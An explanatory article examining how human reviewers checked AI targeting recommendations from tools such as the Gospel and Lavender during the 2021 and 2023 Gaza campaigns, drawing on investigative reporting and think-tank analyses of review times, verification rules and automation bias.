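# Human review of AI targeting recommendations: the 2021 and 2023 Gaza campaigns

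## What do AI targeting tools do, and where does a human check them?

AI targeting tools are programs that search military intelligence for people, buildings or other objects that an armed force might attack. This intelligence includes satellite and drone images, intercepted calls, phone locations and informants' reports, often far more than a staff of analysts could read. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used such tools in Gaza in a short campaign in May 2021 and again in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The IDF maintains that a human analyst always identifies the target and a human commander always decides on the strike. But Yuval Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site Local Call, reported that the army had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects "with little human oversight".

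Specialists call these targeting tools AI decision-support systems. They analyse data and propose or rank options for a person, who then has to decide. A recommendation is a person, building or object that the software proposes as a possible target. The reviewer is the intelligence analyst or officer who checks a recommendation before it goes to a commander.

### Proposing a target and attacking one

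Autonomous weapons work differently from targeting tools. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention once a person has activated it. Its sensors measure heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and the weapon attacks when the readings fit a stored profile. The simplest example is a landmine, which contains no AI and is laid by someone who cannot know who will step on it or when.

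A decision-support system gives its output to a person. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) write that this output may flag relevant information, forecast something such as an enemy troop movement, or recommend an action, for example by nominating a target. They also find that autonomous weapons are used at the moment of attack, while decision-support systems can be used from much earlier, when staff draw up target lists, until after the attack, when staff assess the damage.

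Errors also lead to harm differently in the two kinds of system. If the software misidentifies a civilian as a fighter (a false positive), an autonomous weapon will attack that civilian unless something stops it. With a decision-support system, the error causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that safeguards for decision support must address whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output.

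The distinction between recommending a target and engaging it is less clear in practice. The American Patriot air-defence system can fire the same missile in two modes. In manual mode, an operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has selected. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages it without an operator's decision. If an operator in manual mode approved every target without checking it, the results would be the same as in auto-fire mode.

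Whether a targeting tool counts as an autonomous weapon still matters. Governments have argued about autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years developing an international instrument, though without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the governmental experts' working draft, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A program that proposes a house as a target does not fit that description, because an analyst has to intervene before a strike, though the ordinary law of war still binds whoever uses the program.

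Academic writers often express the difference with the phrase "human in the loop", which roughly matches the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. If the IDF's account is right, its tools have a human in the loop. But the phrase means only that a person is involved, regardless of how much that person knows or can do.

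### From intelligence to strike, as the IDF describes it

The fullest official account is the IDF's statement *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024), first published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026. It describes what the regulations require but gives no figures for how long reviewers spend on a recommendation or how many they reject, so it is good evidence of the rules but much weaker evidence of how reviewers apply them.

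As an invented example, suppose the software recommends a three-storey house in Gaza City as a target because intercepted calls seem to come from the address and drone footage shows men carrying crates inside at night.

Before the software is used, intelligence staff collect images, intercepts, informants' reports, captured documents and public posts, and analysts assess and categorise them. Because these analysts see the raw material, they have the best chance of noticing an unreliable informant or a mistranslated call. If they link calls to the wrong house, the mistake enters the data the software uses.

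The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) then combines the datasets and suggests physical objects for the analyst to concentrate on. People decided earlier what the program should look for, but nobody makes a decision about the house or checks for errors at this step. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a tool that ranks potential targets influences which ones its users see and focus on. A reviewer will find it harder to notice what the program left out than to reject a bad suggestion.

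The analyst's examination is the main human check. Under the IDF's rules, the analyst must independently examine the basis and validity of the suggestion, looking at the sources behind it and at other information "to the extent additional sources are relevant". The analyst then determines whether the house counts as a military objective. An analyst who does this properly might find that the crates hold vegetables for a ground-floor shop, that the footage is four months old, or that the calls came from next door. The additional sources matter because an analyst who rereads only the intercepts and footage that the software used can catch a bad inference from them, but would have no reason to doubt a call that someone linked to the wrong address.

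It is also unclear how much the analyst can see of how the machine reached its recommendation. In *Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, research fellow Noah Sylvia mentions a "reported lack of output detailing reasons for target selection". The IDF says that the analyst considers the sources behind a recommendation. That is useful, but a list of sources does not explain why they led the machine to recommend one house rather than its neighbours. Sylvia adds that the IDF's stated goal is a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and the analyst's, and that the IDF has not described what happens when the two disagree.

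An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the analyst's finding. The IDF does not say what this officer reviews, but it is presumably the file the analyst compiled. A second reader can notice thin evidence, a skipped procedure or a conclusion that goes further than the facts support, but will find it much harder to notice a fact that was never in the file.

The air force does not have to attack the house straight away, because planners choose their strikes from a "target bank", a stored list of approved targets. According to Sylvia's RUSI commentary, Israel announced a targeting directorate in 2019 to build up this bank before a war began, because the air force had run out of targets after a few weeks in earlier conflicts. The imaginary house could stay in the bank for months, while one family moves out and two others move in.

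The IDF leaves the assessment of a strike's legality and civilian harm to "the relevant professionals", and Sylvia writes that military lawyers must sign off on every target, even when there are hundreds in a single day. The people who make the assessment should have the strike's expected military advantage and the planners' estimate of how many civilians it will kill or injure. The rules require them to judge each strike individually, using all reasonably available information, and forbid them to approve a whole category of strikes at once. They could catch an estimate that omits the families on a building's upper floors, or a plan whose expected civilian harm is far out of proportion to the advantage of destroying a few crates of rifles. They would struggle to discover that the target is the wrong house, because they rely largely on the file for its identification.

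The IDF's text is not quite clear about when proportionality is assessed. In one passage the assessment comes after the approval of a target, and in another it comes before the approval of an attack. The passages are consistent if approving a target and approving an attack are separate steps, as the existence of a target bank suggests.

The operational commander makes the final decision, after weighing operational, policy, humanitarian and legal considerations. The IDF stresses that the intelligence officers who identify a target do not also decide to strike it. This separation helps because the commander has no stake in the analyst's theory about the crates, and may see that the strike no longer serves a purpose or that displaced people have filled the street since morning. But it also leaves the final decision to the person furthest from the raw intelligence.

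On this description, several people approve a target, but only the analyst has a good chance of catching some errors, such as when the calls came from next door. The officer, the lawyer and the commander mostly work from what the analyst passes on, so their approvals are not three more independent checks of the evidence.

### Right target, lawful target, acceptable strike

"A human checked the target" can mean quite different things, because there are three questions to ask about any recommendation.

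Whether a target is the right person or object is a question of fact, such as whether the calls came from this house or whether the man who carries this phone is the man in the intelligence file.

A target may be unlawful even when the facts about it are correct. The IDF's procedure allows strikes on objects that make an effective contribution to military action by their nature, location, purpose or use, and on people who belong to an organised armed group or take a direct part in hostilities. An analyst may correctly identify a man who works for a Hamas-run ministry, for example, but he may have no part in the fighting. Houses are hard to judge because they are not military by nature, so their status depends on how people use them. The ICRC warns that such judgements rest on "nuanced, context-dependent cues" and adds that a person's status can change rapidly before a strike.

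Whether a strike on a lawful target is acceptable can depend on the time of day and the size of the bomb, because thirty people may be asleep around the target. An approval given months earlier therefore cannot settle whether the strike is acceptable when it is carried out.

The Israeli tools that appear most often in the reporting bear on different parts of this:

- The Gospel puts out suggestions of buildings and other physical objects for an analyst to examine.
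- Lavender, by insiders' accounts, puts out scores that mark people as likely militants, while the IDF calls it a database that cross-references existing intelligence and denies that it is a list of people eligible for attack.
- "Where's Daddy?" reportedly puts out an alert when mobile-phone data place a previously chosen target at a given location.

Outsiders disagree about how much the Gospel does. Media reports say it produces finished targets, including a likely number of civilian casualties. In the RUSI commentary, Sylvia calls that degree of sophistication improbable and thinks it much more likely that the software finds patterns and marks areas of interest while people create the actual target. Even if the media reports are right, some of the three questions stay open. An alert from "Where's Daddy?" is about a phone, and does not establish whether the right man is holding it or who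 else is in the house.

Three principles of the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, apply to targeting. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to verify targets and spare civilians, for instance through their choice of weapon and timing.

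These duties fall on people. In a submission to the United Nations, the ICRC accepts that commanders may use decision-support tools and thinks that well-designed ones, used properly, may reduce civilian harm. But it holds that humans must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or carry out are lawful, and that they remain accountable for that judgment.

Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, may reduce the person who signs off to a "passive approver". Their warning is about such systems in general and is not a finding about any Israeli unit. Sebastian Ben Daniel (2026) makes a similar argument about Gaza in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinion essay for +972 Magazine. He argues that when software can produce targets by the thousand and people can approve them in seconds,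 a human sign-off reveals very little about who is dying or why.

Sylvia comes close to the opposite conclusion in the RUSI commentary. Israel's surveillance of Gaza is so dense, and its military lawyers are so closely involved, that it seems to Sylvia beyond reasonable doubt that human operators approve and strike every target with full knowledge. Sylvia infers this from what the IDF as an institution is able to know, but that knowledge may never reach the person who signs. The IDF's archives may contain a clear picture of the vegetables in those crates, but the analyst who approved the house may have had no time to look for it, no access to it, or a superior who wanted the list finished by evening. A human signature may add little if the person signing has little time, little information or no practical power to refuse.

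## What was new in the May 2021 campaign?

On 10 May 2021 Hamas fired about 150 rockets at Israel, and Israel responded with Operation Guardian of the Walls, eleven days of air strikes on Gaza. The IDF says it first used the Gospel operationally in this campaign, and Israeli officers were soon calling it the first AI war. Slashdot's *Jerusalem Post: Israel's Gaza Strip Bombing Was 'World's First AI War'* quotes a senior intelligence officer calling AI "a key component and power multiplier", and names three programs from Unit 8200, the IDF's signals intelligence unit: Alchemist, the Gospel and Depth of Wisdom.

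The Israeli military had used software to pick out suspects before, but in 2021 the software's suggestions led to air strikes. Ben Daniel told medico, a German aid organisation, that from 2016 the army screened Palestinians' social media posts for signs of future lone attackers and arrested thousands of young people as a result. By his account, the army never caught any of them with a knife.

### Why the IDF wanted more targets

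Israel's previous large war in Gaza lasted 50 days in 2014. Ben Daniel says the target bank held 400 to 500 targets and the air force got through most of them within a few days, faster than the few weeks RUSI gives for earlier conflicts. Staff then had to find more during the war. JINSA's *Gaza Conflict 2021 Assessment* (2021), a study by retired American officers for the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, counts over 1,500 targets hit in 2021 and about as many in 2014. If these numbers are right, at least two thirds of the 2014 targets were not in the bank when that war began.

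Aviv Kochavi, chief of staff during the 2021 campaign, had built his doctrine around this problem. Hayman and Kaduri (2023), writing for an Israeli security institute, explain that "exposure" was central to the doctrine because an army cannot destroy an enemy it lacks accurate information about. Kochavi wanted a great many accurate strikes. According to JINSA, the IDF also wanted wars to be short, with heavy strikes from the start, before foreign pressure for a ceasefire could build. Striking at that rate uses up a target bank very quickly.

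The targeting directorate was meant to keep the target bank full. JNS's *IDF identifies 'as many targets in a month as it did in a year'* dates the directorate's creation to March 2019, and Kochavi later said it had hundreds of officers and soldiers.

The old method was slow partly because of the checking. The Washington Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, reports that analysts had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources and keep the information up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it. Yossi Sariel, who took command of Unit 8200 in February 2021, had written in a book that AI could "blast open" this "human bottleneck". Some of the bottleneck was dispensable clerical work, such as searching one database after another for the same address, but some of it was analysts looking for the required second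 source.

### How the Gospel narrows the search

The IDF describes the Gospel as a tool that combines datasets and suggests objects to an analyst. The Washington Post adds that Unit 8200 and the Mossad, Israel's foreign spy agency, had put military intelligence into a single store known as "the pool", which hundreds of specialised algorithms search. Their estimates feed into the Gospel, which analysts can query.

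One of these algorithms searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging around a buried rocket. Suppose it finds such fabric in a field outside Khan Younis. This is weak evidence, since a farmer might own the same fabric. But if phones belonging to known Hamas members have also been in the field at night, and a ground sensor has picked up digging, the three signs together are much stronger evidence than any one alone. An analyst working through the datasets one at a time might never connect them.

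A former officer told The Washington Post that the tools compressed a week's work into 30 minutes. He was describing time saved on searching. Someone still has to find out what is under the fabric, which may take as long as before.

Fusing data can also make evidence look stronger than it is. If an analyst attached a phone number to the wrong man, his supposed calls and visits to the field both rest on that one mistake, but the program might count them as two signs. A reviewer who wants two independent sources has to trace each sign back to its source data.

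Some of the inputs were also poor. The Washington Post reports that an audit found a language-processing tool less accurate than a human officer, and that some Arabic-language systems misinterpreted important slang. Hamas members often used *batikh*, the word for watermelon, to mean a bomb, and the software could not distinguish these conversations from ones about fruit.

JINSA also found a weakness in the training data. The IDF had plenty of examples of targets for its algorithms to learn from, but it had not kept records of the intelligence that analysts had examined and rejected. A program trained this way can learn what rocket sites have in common, but it has much less chance to learn what distinguishes a rocket site from a farmer's covered trench, because its training data doesn't include the trenches that analysts examined and ruled out. In *Israel is using an AI system to find targets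 in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, JINSA's vice president Blaise Misztal said he hoped the IDF had since corrected this.

Analysts seem to have been able to see some of the basis for the program's predictions. According to The Washington Post, they could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it, so the lack of stated reasons that RUSI mentions appears to have been less than complete. Senior commanders had less information. The intelligence reports they received did not distinguish an algorithm's finding from a human source's, so a commander who wanted to be more careful with the algorithm's findings would not have known which ones they were. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official told the newspaper.

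The IDF also used software to plan the strikes. Sylvia (2025), in *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza*, reports that Fire Factory was first used in combat in the 2021 campaign. This system analysed large amounts of data so that staff could quickly plan air strikes on buildings that the Gospel had helped to find. JINSA mentions a battlefield management system that matched targets with precision-guided weapons, but it is unclear whether this was Fire Factory. Faster planning leaves less time to notice a mistake between a target's approval and the strike.

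### A hundred targets in a day

The best-known figures on the campaign come from Kochavi's 2023 Ynet interview, *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*. He said the IDF used to produce 50 targets in Gaza a year, but that in May 2021 the machine produced 100 in a single day, and the IDF attacked half of them.

Both the software and the fighting itself helped the IDF find targets faster. Kochavi was comparing a day of war with a year that was presumably mostly quiet, and fighters who launch rockets or run for a tunnel reveal positions they would have kept hidden in peacetime. JINSA reports that aircraft, drones and tanks collected this information during the fighting, and that the IDF found several hundred new targets in a matter of days, after using up much of its prepared list.

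It is also doubtful that the machine generated 100 targets on a typical day. Kochavi said at one point that it generated 100 "every day", which would make 1,100 over eleven days, with about 550 attacked. But Brumfiel reports that only about 200 of the 1,500 targets struck in 2021 came from the Gospel. Either 100 was a peak, or Kochavi was counting the output of the whole directorate, including its human analysts.

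Business Insider's *Israel lets AI help it figure out where to bomb* (2023) made the comparison worse by putting the increase in available targets at over 70,000 per cent. Multiplying Kochavi's 100 targets a day by 365 and comparing the result with 50 a year gives roughly that figure. Nobody has claimed that the IDF found 36,500 targets in Gaza in any year before October 2023.

In November 2022, Kochavi had given a far smaller figure, saying that the IDF now produced a year's worth of targets in a month or two, depending on the arena. Tal Mimran, a law lecturer who has worked for the Israeli government on targeting, gave Brumfiel an estimate between the two. The speed-ups in the table come from simple division.

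| Who gave the figures | Where | Before | With the software | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kochavi, November 2022 | JNS | A year's targets | The same number in one or two months | 6 to 12 times |
| Mimran, December 2023 | Brumfiel | 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, by 20 officers | About 200 in 10 to 12 days | 50 to 120 times |
| Kochavi, 2023 | Ynet | 50 targets in a year | 100 in a day | 730 times |

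Kochavi's figures of 50 and 100 may also use "target" in different senses. Under the old method, a target was something that an analyst had confirmed and an officer and a lawyer had approved. Mimran speaks of what the software can "suggest", while Kochavi called its output "actionable targets", which leaves it unclear whether reviewers had already checked them. If the 100 were unreviewed recommendations, he was comparing them with 50 approved targets.

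The fact that the IDF attacked half of the recommended targets also doesn't show how many recommendations reviewers rejected. The air force might have run out of time to attack the others, the commander might have preferred different targets, or the war might have ended. Nor does an attack prove that a recommendation was correct. Kochavi didn't say how many of the 100 were wrong or how many hours reviewers spent on them. In a ten-hour shift, ten analysts could give each of 100 recommendations an hour, but one analyst could give each only six minutes.

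Kochavi also wanted to prove a skeptical general wrong. He told Ynet that the general had said to him before the campaign that artificial intelligence does not win wars, and that he asked the general afterwards, "So, what were you saying?" In the same interview, though, he warned that AI could push humans out of decision-making altogether, but he was talking about society in general and did not apply the warning to his own directorate.

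### Finding unknown militants from known ones

In 2021 Unit 8200 was also using AI to look for people. The commander of its AI centre, whom the Israeli press calls only "Colonel Yoav", spoke about this in a public talk at Tel Aviv University after the campaign. According to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, he described a system that uses a list of people whom intelligence has already incriminated to find other dangerous people. He said it did in seconds what had once taken hundreds of investigators weeks.

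The Jerusalem Post quotes him on the method. The unit takes the original group, works out its circle of personal connections, calculates "relevant features" and ranks the results. If the original group were thirty members of an anti-tank squad, for example, the program might find everyone they call and then look for people with similar habits. The top results might include a thirty-first member unknown to the IDF, and a cousin who repairs their cars and talks to all of them every week. Both men would be listed because of their contacts, so the analyst would need another kind of evidence to tell them apart.

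Yoav said that the tools had helped the IDF to target at least two Hamas commanders and to produce 200 new targets, a number that had sometimes taken almost a year to produce. He called this "breaking the human barrier". The Washington Post, describing what seems to be the same talk, gives a figure of 450 targets and says the IDF hit them. The figure of 200 has more support. The Post also dates the eleven-day war to June instead of May, so its figure may be a careless error. It is not clear what the 200 targets were. Brumfiel credits them to the Gospel. *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, credits them to the tool that found the missile and anti-tank men, and calls them "target options". A reviewer would need to ask different questions about people and buildings, and the published figures do not separate them.

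Israel Defense also reports that the unit updated the system about 150 times during the operation, or nearly fourteen times a day. Frequent updates may well have corrected errors quickly, but they leave little time to test each version before it affects a strike. They would also have made it hard for reviewers to learn which kinds of suggestion to distrust, since the program kept changing.

Yoav's description resembles what insiders later said about Lavender, which The Washington Post dates to 2020. The resemblance suggests, but does not establish, that the two are the same program.

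### How people reviewed the recommendations in 2021

JINSA gives the fullest account. Analysts reviewed what the algorithms flagged, working in what the IDF called "man-machine teams". Lawyers at the IDF's Southern Command approved targets during pre-planning, and air force lawyers might then examine the method of attack. The chief of staff personally approved the most important targets, such as high-rise buildings. JINSA's retired officers concluded that the IDF had complied with the law of war.

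They knew targeting from their own careers and questioned the IDF for dozens of hours, so their account of the procedure deserves some weight. But they depended on the IDF for their information, and JINSA works to promote military cooperation between the United States and Israel. Approval during pre-planning also fits the targets the IDF had prepared before the war much better than the several hundred it found in the second week, when it presumably had far less time for each.

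The strike that JINSA examines most closely is the one on al-Jalaa, a 12-storey building that housed the Associated Press and Al Jazeera. The air force destroyed it on 15 May because the IDF believed that Hamas was developing electronic warfare equipment inside. The IDF telephoned the occupants first and waited until it judged that everyone had left, and nobody died. This is good evidence of the care that the IDF could take over a famous building, but it does not show how an analyst dealt with a machine's suggestion, because JINSA says only that Israeli intelligence identified the target.

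The casualty figures also don't show how well human review worked. Israeli estimates put the deaths in Gaza at 264, including 120 civilians, which JINSA considers impressively low. But warnings and precise weapons can keep deaths down even when the target is wrong. If Brumfiel's figure is right, about 1,300 of the 1,500 targets did not come from the Gospel.

Ben Daniel agrees with JINSA on the main point. He told medico that a human reviewed every target the system suggested in 2021, and that the rules were stricter than they later became. His account carries some weight because he is so hostile to the later practice, but he does not say how he knows this or what the review consisted of. His description would fit a glance at a screen as well as a day's work.

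One published confirmation time comes from The Jerusalem Post's visit to the target bank's headquarters two years later, before the next war began. Bob (2023), in *Inside the IDF's Intelligence Target Bank Headquarters*, wrote that staff could now confirm a new target in three minutes, down from 24 hours. The IDF told him that its standards were higher than ever, and that the staff were 24 or 25 on average and had completed an intense three-month course. Three minutes might be enough if the software had already gathered everything and the case was obvious, but it would not be enough to trace a phone number back to the analyst who first attached it to a name.

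A count of how often reviewers rejected targets in 2021 would be more useful than any of this. The IDF has not published one, and it may be unable to produce one now if it was still discarding rejected targets during the campaign.

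## What do insiders say about human review after October 2023?

There is much more testimony about reviewers in the war that began in October 2023, nearly all of it from anonymous soldiers and officers. The Washington Post notes that describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel, so their caution is understandable. Because of the anonymity, readers have to trust the journalists about who these people were and what they could have seen. The most important accounts come from four investigations and a film, and the same person may appear in more than one of them.

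### A checklist for the Gospel

+972 Magazine and Local Call published the first of these, "A mass assassination factory", at the end of November 2023, less than eight weeks into the war. According to Common Dreams' *Israel's AI-Aided Bomb Targeting Creates Massacre 'Factory' in Gaza*, the two outlets interviewed seven current and former Israeli intelligence officials, some of whom had taken part in the war. The title quotes a former officer.

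The best-known testimony about review came from one person who had worked in the IDF's targeting directorate. This source said that staff prepared targets automatically and followed a checklist. The source also said that they worked quickly, with "no time to delve deep into the target", and believed their superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced.

A checklist could help if it required analysts to find a second, independent source, but a wrong address would pass if they only had to confirm that every field in the file had an entry. The source didn't say which kind the directorate used. The incentive is more worrying, because an analyst who spends an hour discovering that some suspicious calls came from the house next door adds nothing to the day's total.

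This is one person's view of one workplace, and the quotation is undated. The directorate was more than four years old by then, so the source may have been describing peacetime as well as the war.

The demand for new targets grew after 7 October. Earlier in 2023 the officer in charge of the target bank had told The Jerusalem Post that the IDF could generate targets faster than it attacked them. But two people told The Washington Post that the bank ran low in the new war, and that the IDF used the Gospel to refill it while the bombing continued.

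### Lavender and the 20-second check

The Lavender investigation followed on 3 April 2024. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI that generated human targets. He identifies several by an initial. B., a senior officer whom the army drafted immediately after 7 October, served in a target operations room and gives the most detailed testimony about review.

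In earlier wars, these officers said, a "human target" was a senior commander whom the air force could bomb in his home. Before listing a man as a human target, an officer had to cross-check the evidence of his rank, find his address and phone number, and establish when he was home. The IDF called this "incrimination", and its staff could do it for a few dozen men. After 7 October the IDF decided that Hamas military wing members of any rank were human targets. According to B., Israeli intelligence didn't know who the junior members were, because it had not routinely tracked them. An analyst checking a junior suspect would therefore often have had little earlier intelligence to compare with the program's output.

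For about the first two weeks, officers used Lavender only as an aid. Intelligence staff then checked a random sample of several hundred people it had picked and judged that it was right about 90 per cent of the time. On that basis, the army gave officers general approval to adopt Lavender's lists. From then on, the sources said, officers did not have to find out why the program had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence, and were expected to treat its output much like an order.

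The sample check was a form of human review, perhaps a thorough one, but it tested the program as a whole. An officer couldn't use it to determine whether the program was right about a particular man outside the sample.

Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants, which is not a count of people whom the IDF killed or attacked. B. said that the figure was a peak and that it kept changing, depending on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. The IDF denies that any kill list existed.

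The officers described review becoming less strict, even though reviewers could have dropped every doubtful name from a list of that length and still had thousands left. B. said that superiors shouted at his team for more targets, and that on days when too few people scored highly enough, the team attacked people with lower scores.

B. also gave the most quoted figure in the controversy, saying that he would "invest 20 seconds for each target", do dozens a day, and contribute nothing beyond "a stamp of approval". He spent the 20 seconds checking that the target was a man, which he could do by listening to a voice. Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, have no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice meant that the program had probably made a mistake.

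If a man marked by Lavender had given his phone to his wife, B. would hear a woman and stop the strike, but if he had given it to his brother, B. would hear a man and approve it. By B.'s own account, most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that had passed to a son, a brother or some other man, and his check could not catch these.

The number of targets doesn't fully explain why the check was so short. At 20 seconds each, B. could check even 60 targets in 20 minutes. He may have had other duties for the rest of his shift, but he attributed the short check to trust in the system. He said the staff had made fuller checks at first and reduced them to this one after finding that the system was usually right.

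Only one person is known to have described spending 20 seconds on a target, and he was talking about his own work. Reports differ on whether he was also the officer who praised the machine's coldness. Abraham attributes both remarks to B., but the Guardian, which received the six officers' accounts from Abraham before publication, attributes the 20 seconds to "another Lavender user" in a story that Ednews reprinted in part. Press repetition has made the evidence look broader than it is. Fortune (2024) reported a day later that little human review had followed Lavender's choices, but it relied on Abraham's six officers.

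B. said that after the 20-second review, permission to bomb still depended on an examination of the expected civilian harm.

The claim that officers checked whether a target was male has more sources than the claim that they spent 20 seconds on each target. Abraham writes that "sources" said confirming the target was male was the only human check required before the air force bombed the home of a junior suspect whom Lavender had marked. One officer defended this. He thought verifying a senior commander was worth an intelligence officer's time, but said that "in war, there is no time to incriminate every target", and that he was willing to accept the machine's margin of error for the rest.

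B. defended the system, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Everyone in his unit, including him, had lost people on 7 October, he said. "The machine did it coldly." His point is serious, since a reviewer who wants revenge is a poor safeguard. But a calmer reviewer from another unit might also have solved that problem, and could still have noticed when a phone had changed hands.

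### Was the target still at home?

Lavender marked people but did not provide a location to strike, so officers copied names from its lists into tracking programs such as "Where's Daddy?". When a listed man's phone appeared to have arrived at his home, a targeting officer received an alert and marked the house for bombing.

Decisions about whom to track seem to have received little review. One officer told Abraham that he added about 1,200 names in a single day on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen. He could not have examined them individually, since even one minute for each would have taken 20 hours. "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision," he said, adding that nobody at a high level made such decisions.

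In the last part of Abraham's article, which Green Social Thought reprinted, one source says that officers sometimes double-checked the target's location before a strike and sometimes accepted that he had been in the house within the last few hours. Three sources said they had witnessed a strike on a family's home and that the intended target turned out not to be inside, because nobody had verified his presence in real time. Another source described a case in which intelligence placed the target at home at 8 p.m. and the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. By then he had moved to another house with his family, and two other families with children were in the building that was bombed.

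Checking the tracking data again just before the strike might have prevented this if the man had taken his phone with him, but it would have helped less if he had left it at home and gone to sleep in a tunnel. B.'s account suggests one reason for the delays. He said the air force would come at 5 a.m. and bomb all the houses his team had marked, so a man who came home for dinner could have had the whole night to leave again.

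The IDF also stopped checking the results of many strikes. In previous wars, intelligence staff listened to relatives' phone calls after a strike to learn whether the target had died and who had died with him. Abraham's sources said that the army dropped this step for junior suspects to save time, and that they often didn't know whether they had killed the target. Reviewers who don't hear about their mistakes can't learn from them. B. claims that borrowed phones caused most of the errors, but it isn't clear how he could know this if nobody followed up these strikes.

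The sources disagree about how long this practice lasted. E., another of the six, said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two of the war. Others said that the general approval for Lavender's lists came about two weeks in, and that the army put everyone Lavender had marked into the tracking programs some weeks later, after Israeli brigades had entered Gaza. If E. was right, the bombing stopped at about the time the approval came. E. may have known only one unit's work, or the officers may have remembered the dates imprecisely six months later.

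Abraham's sources said that by April 2024 the army was no longer mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes. E. said the army had wanted to save bombs in case of a war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. Others cited American pressure and the address data, which had become much less useful because most homes were damaged and most people displaced. None said the army had lost confidence in the 20-second check.

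### The New York Times: review depended on the unit

The evidence became much broader on 26 December 2024, when The New York Times published the investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024). Reporters reviewed dozens of military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to vet, approve or strike targets.

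At least eight officers said the amount of verification varied from unit to unit. Some officers would confirm a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his own part in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, a listing by Lavender was enough. The IDF denies that this was its policy and says superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

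In one common method, software compared a phone's location with its owner's home address. When the two roughly matched, it flagged the phone and recorded the calls, and Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to find out whether they had located a wanted militant. B. listened only to hear whether the voice was male. A soldier who listens carefully to what the speaker says can catch the error that B.'s check missed, because a brother who has borrowed the phone will probably talk about his own life. This takes longer and requires good Arabic, and some units instead used software to transcribe and translate the calls.

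Kingsley's description of Lavender is closer to the IDF's than Abraham's is. Sixteen soldiers and officials told The New York Times about databases, one of them code-named Lavender, that listed the phone numbers and home addresses of suspected militants. Six officers said some of the data were out of date. In a unit that treated a listing as confirmation, an old entry could make a civilian a target without anyone looking at newer evidence.

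The New York Times also supports the 2023 source's complaint about numbers. Eleven officers and officials said that the air force went through much of the target bank within days, and five officers said that many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day. Several elite units had more time to look for a small number of senior leaders, while most intelligence units, especially those in infantry divisions preparing to invade, had very little time to find tens of thousands of low-ranking fighters. Even conscientious analysts in these units may have had no chance to work as carefully as those in the elite units.

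Officers also had to check who else was in the building. The most thorough checks could involve hacking the target's phone to listen to the conversations around him, and tracing the phones of the building's other known residents, which could take more than an hour. Seven officials and soldiers said that officers often lacked the time or resources for these checks.

Seventeen insiders said that officers instead routinely used phone data to estimate how many people were in a building. The IDF divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate what share of the residents remained in each. Officers then usually assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. If 24 people had lived in a building before the war and three quarters of the sector's residents seemed to have left, the estimate would be six. That estimate could be wrong if displaced families had moved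 in or phones in the area had no power.

Even a good estimate of civilian risk could be out of date by the time of the strike. Eight officers said hours often passed between the two. In mid-November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer with links to Islamic Jihad, seven hours after intelligence officers had last checked where he was and who was with him. The strike killed two women, but he had already left and survived. One official described the case, and a second person confirmed that the target was no longer there. The delay is the same as in the 8 p.m. case Abraham reported, but the other details differ enough that these were probably separate strikes.

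The best documented finding is also about civilians in buildings. According to internal military assessments, air force analysts spent November and December 2023 urging colleagues to use drones more to check for civilians, and the air force did little or nothing about it for at least several weeks. These assessments are strong evidence because people inside the military wrote them for their own use. They show that some staff recognised a weakness in the checks during the campaign, but not how carefully anyone established that a target was a militant.

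### The Washington Post: from two confirmations to one

Three days later, the Washington Post published its investigation *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024). Its main finding about wartime review comes from two people familiar with the work, who said that the IDF had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a prediction from Lavender, but reduced this to one at the start of the war.

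Human-derived intelligence presumably means material such as an informant's report or a call that an analyst has listened to. When an analyst has two such pieces, a mistake in one may conflict with the other. If one informant says that a man belongs to a rocket squad and another says that he left Hamas in 2019, the analyst knows there is a conflict to resolve. An analyst who needs only one piece may stop after the first informant.

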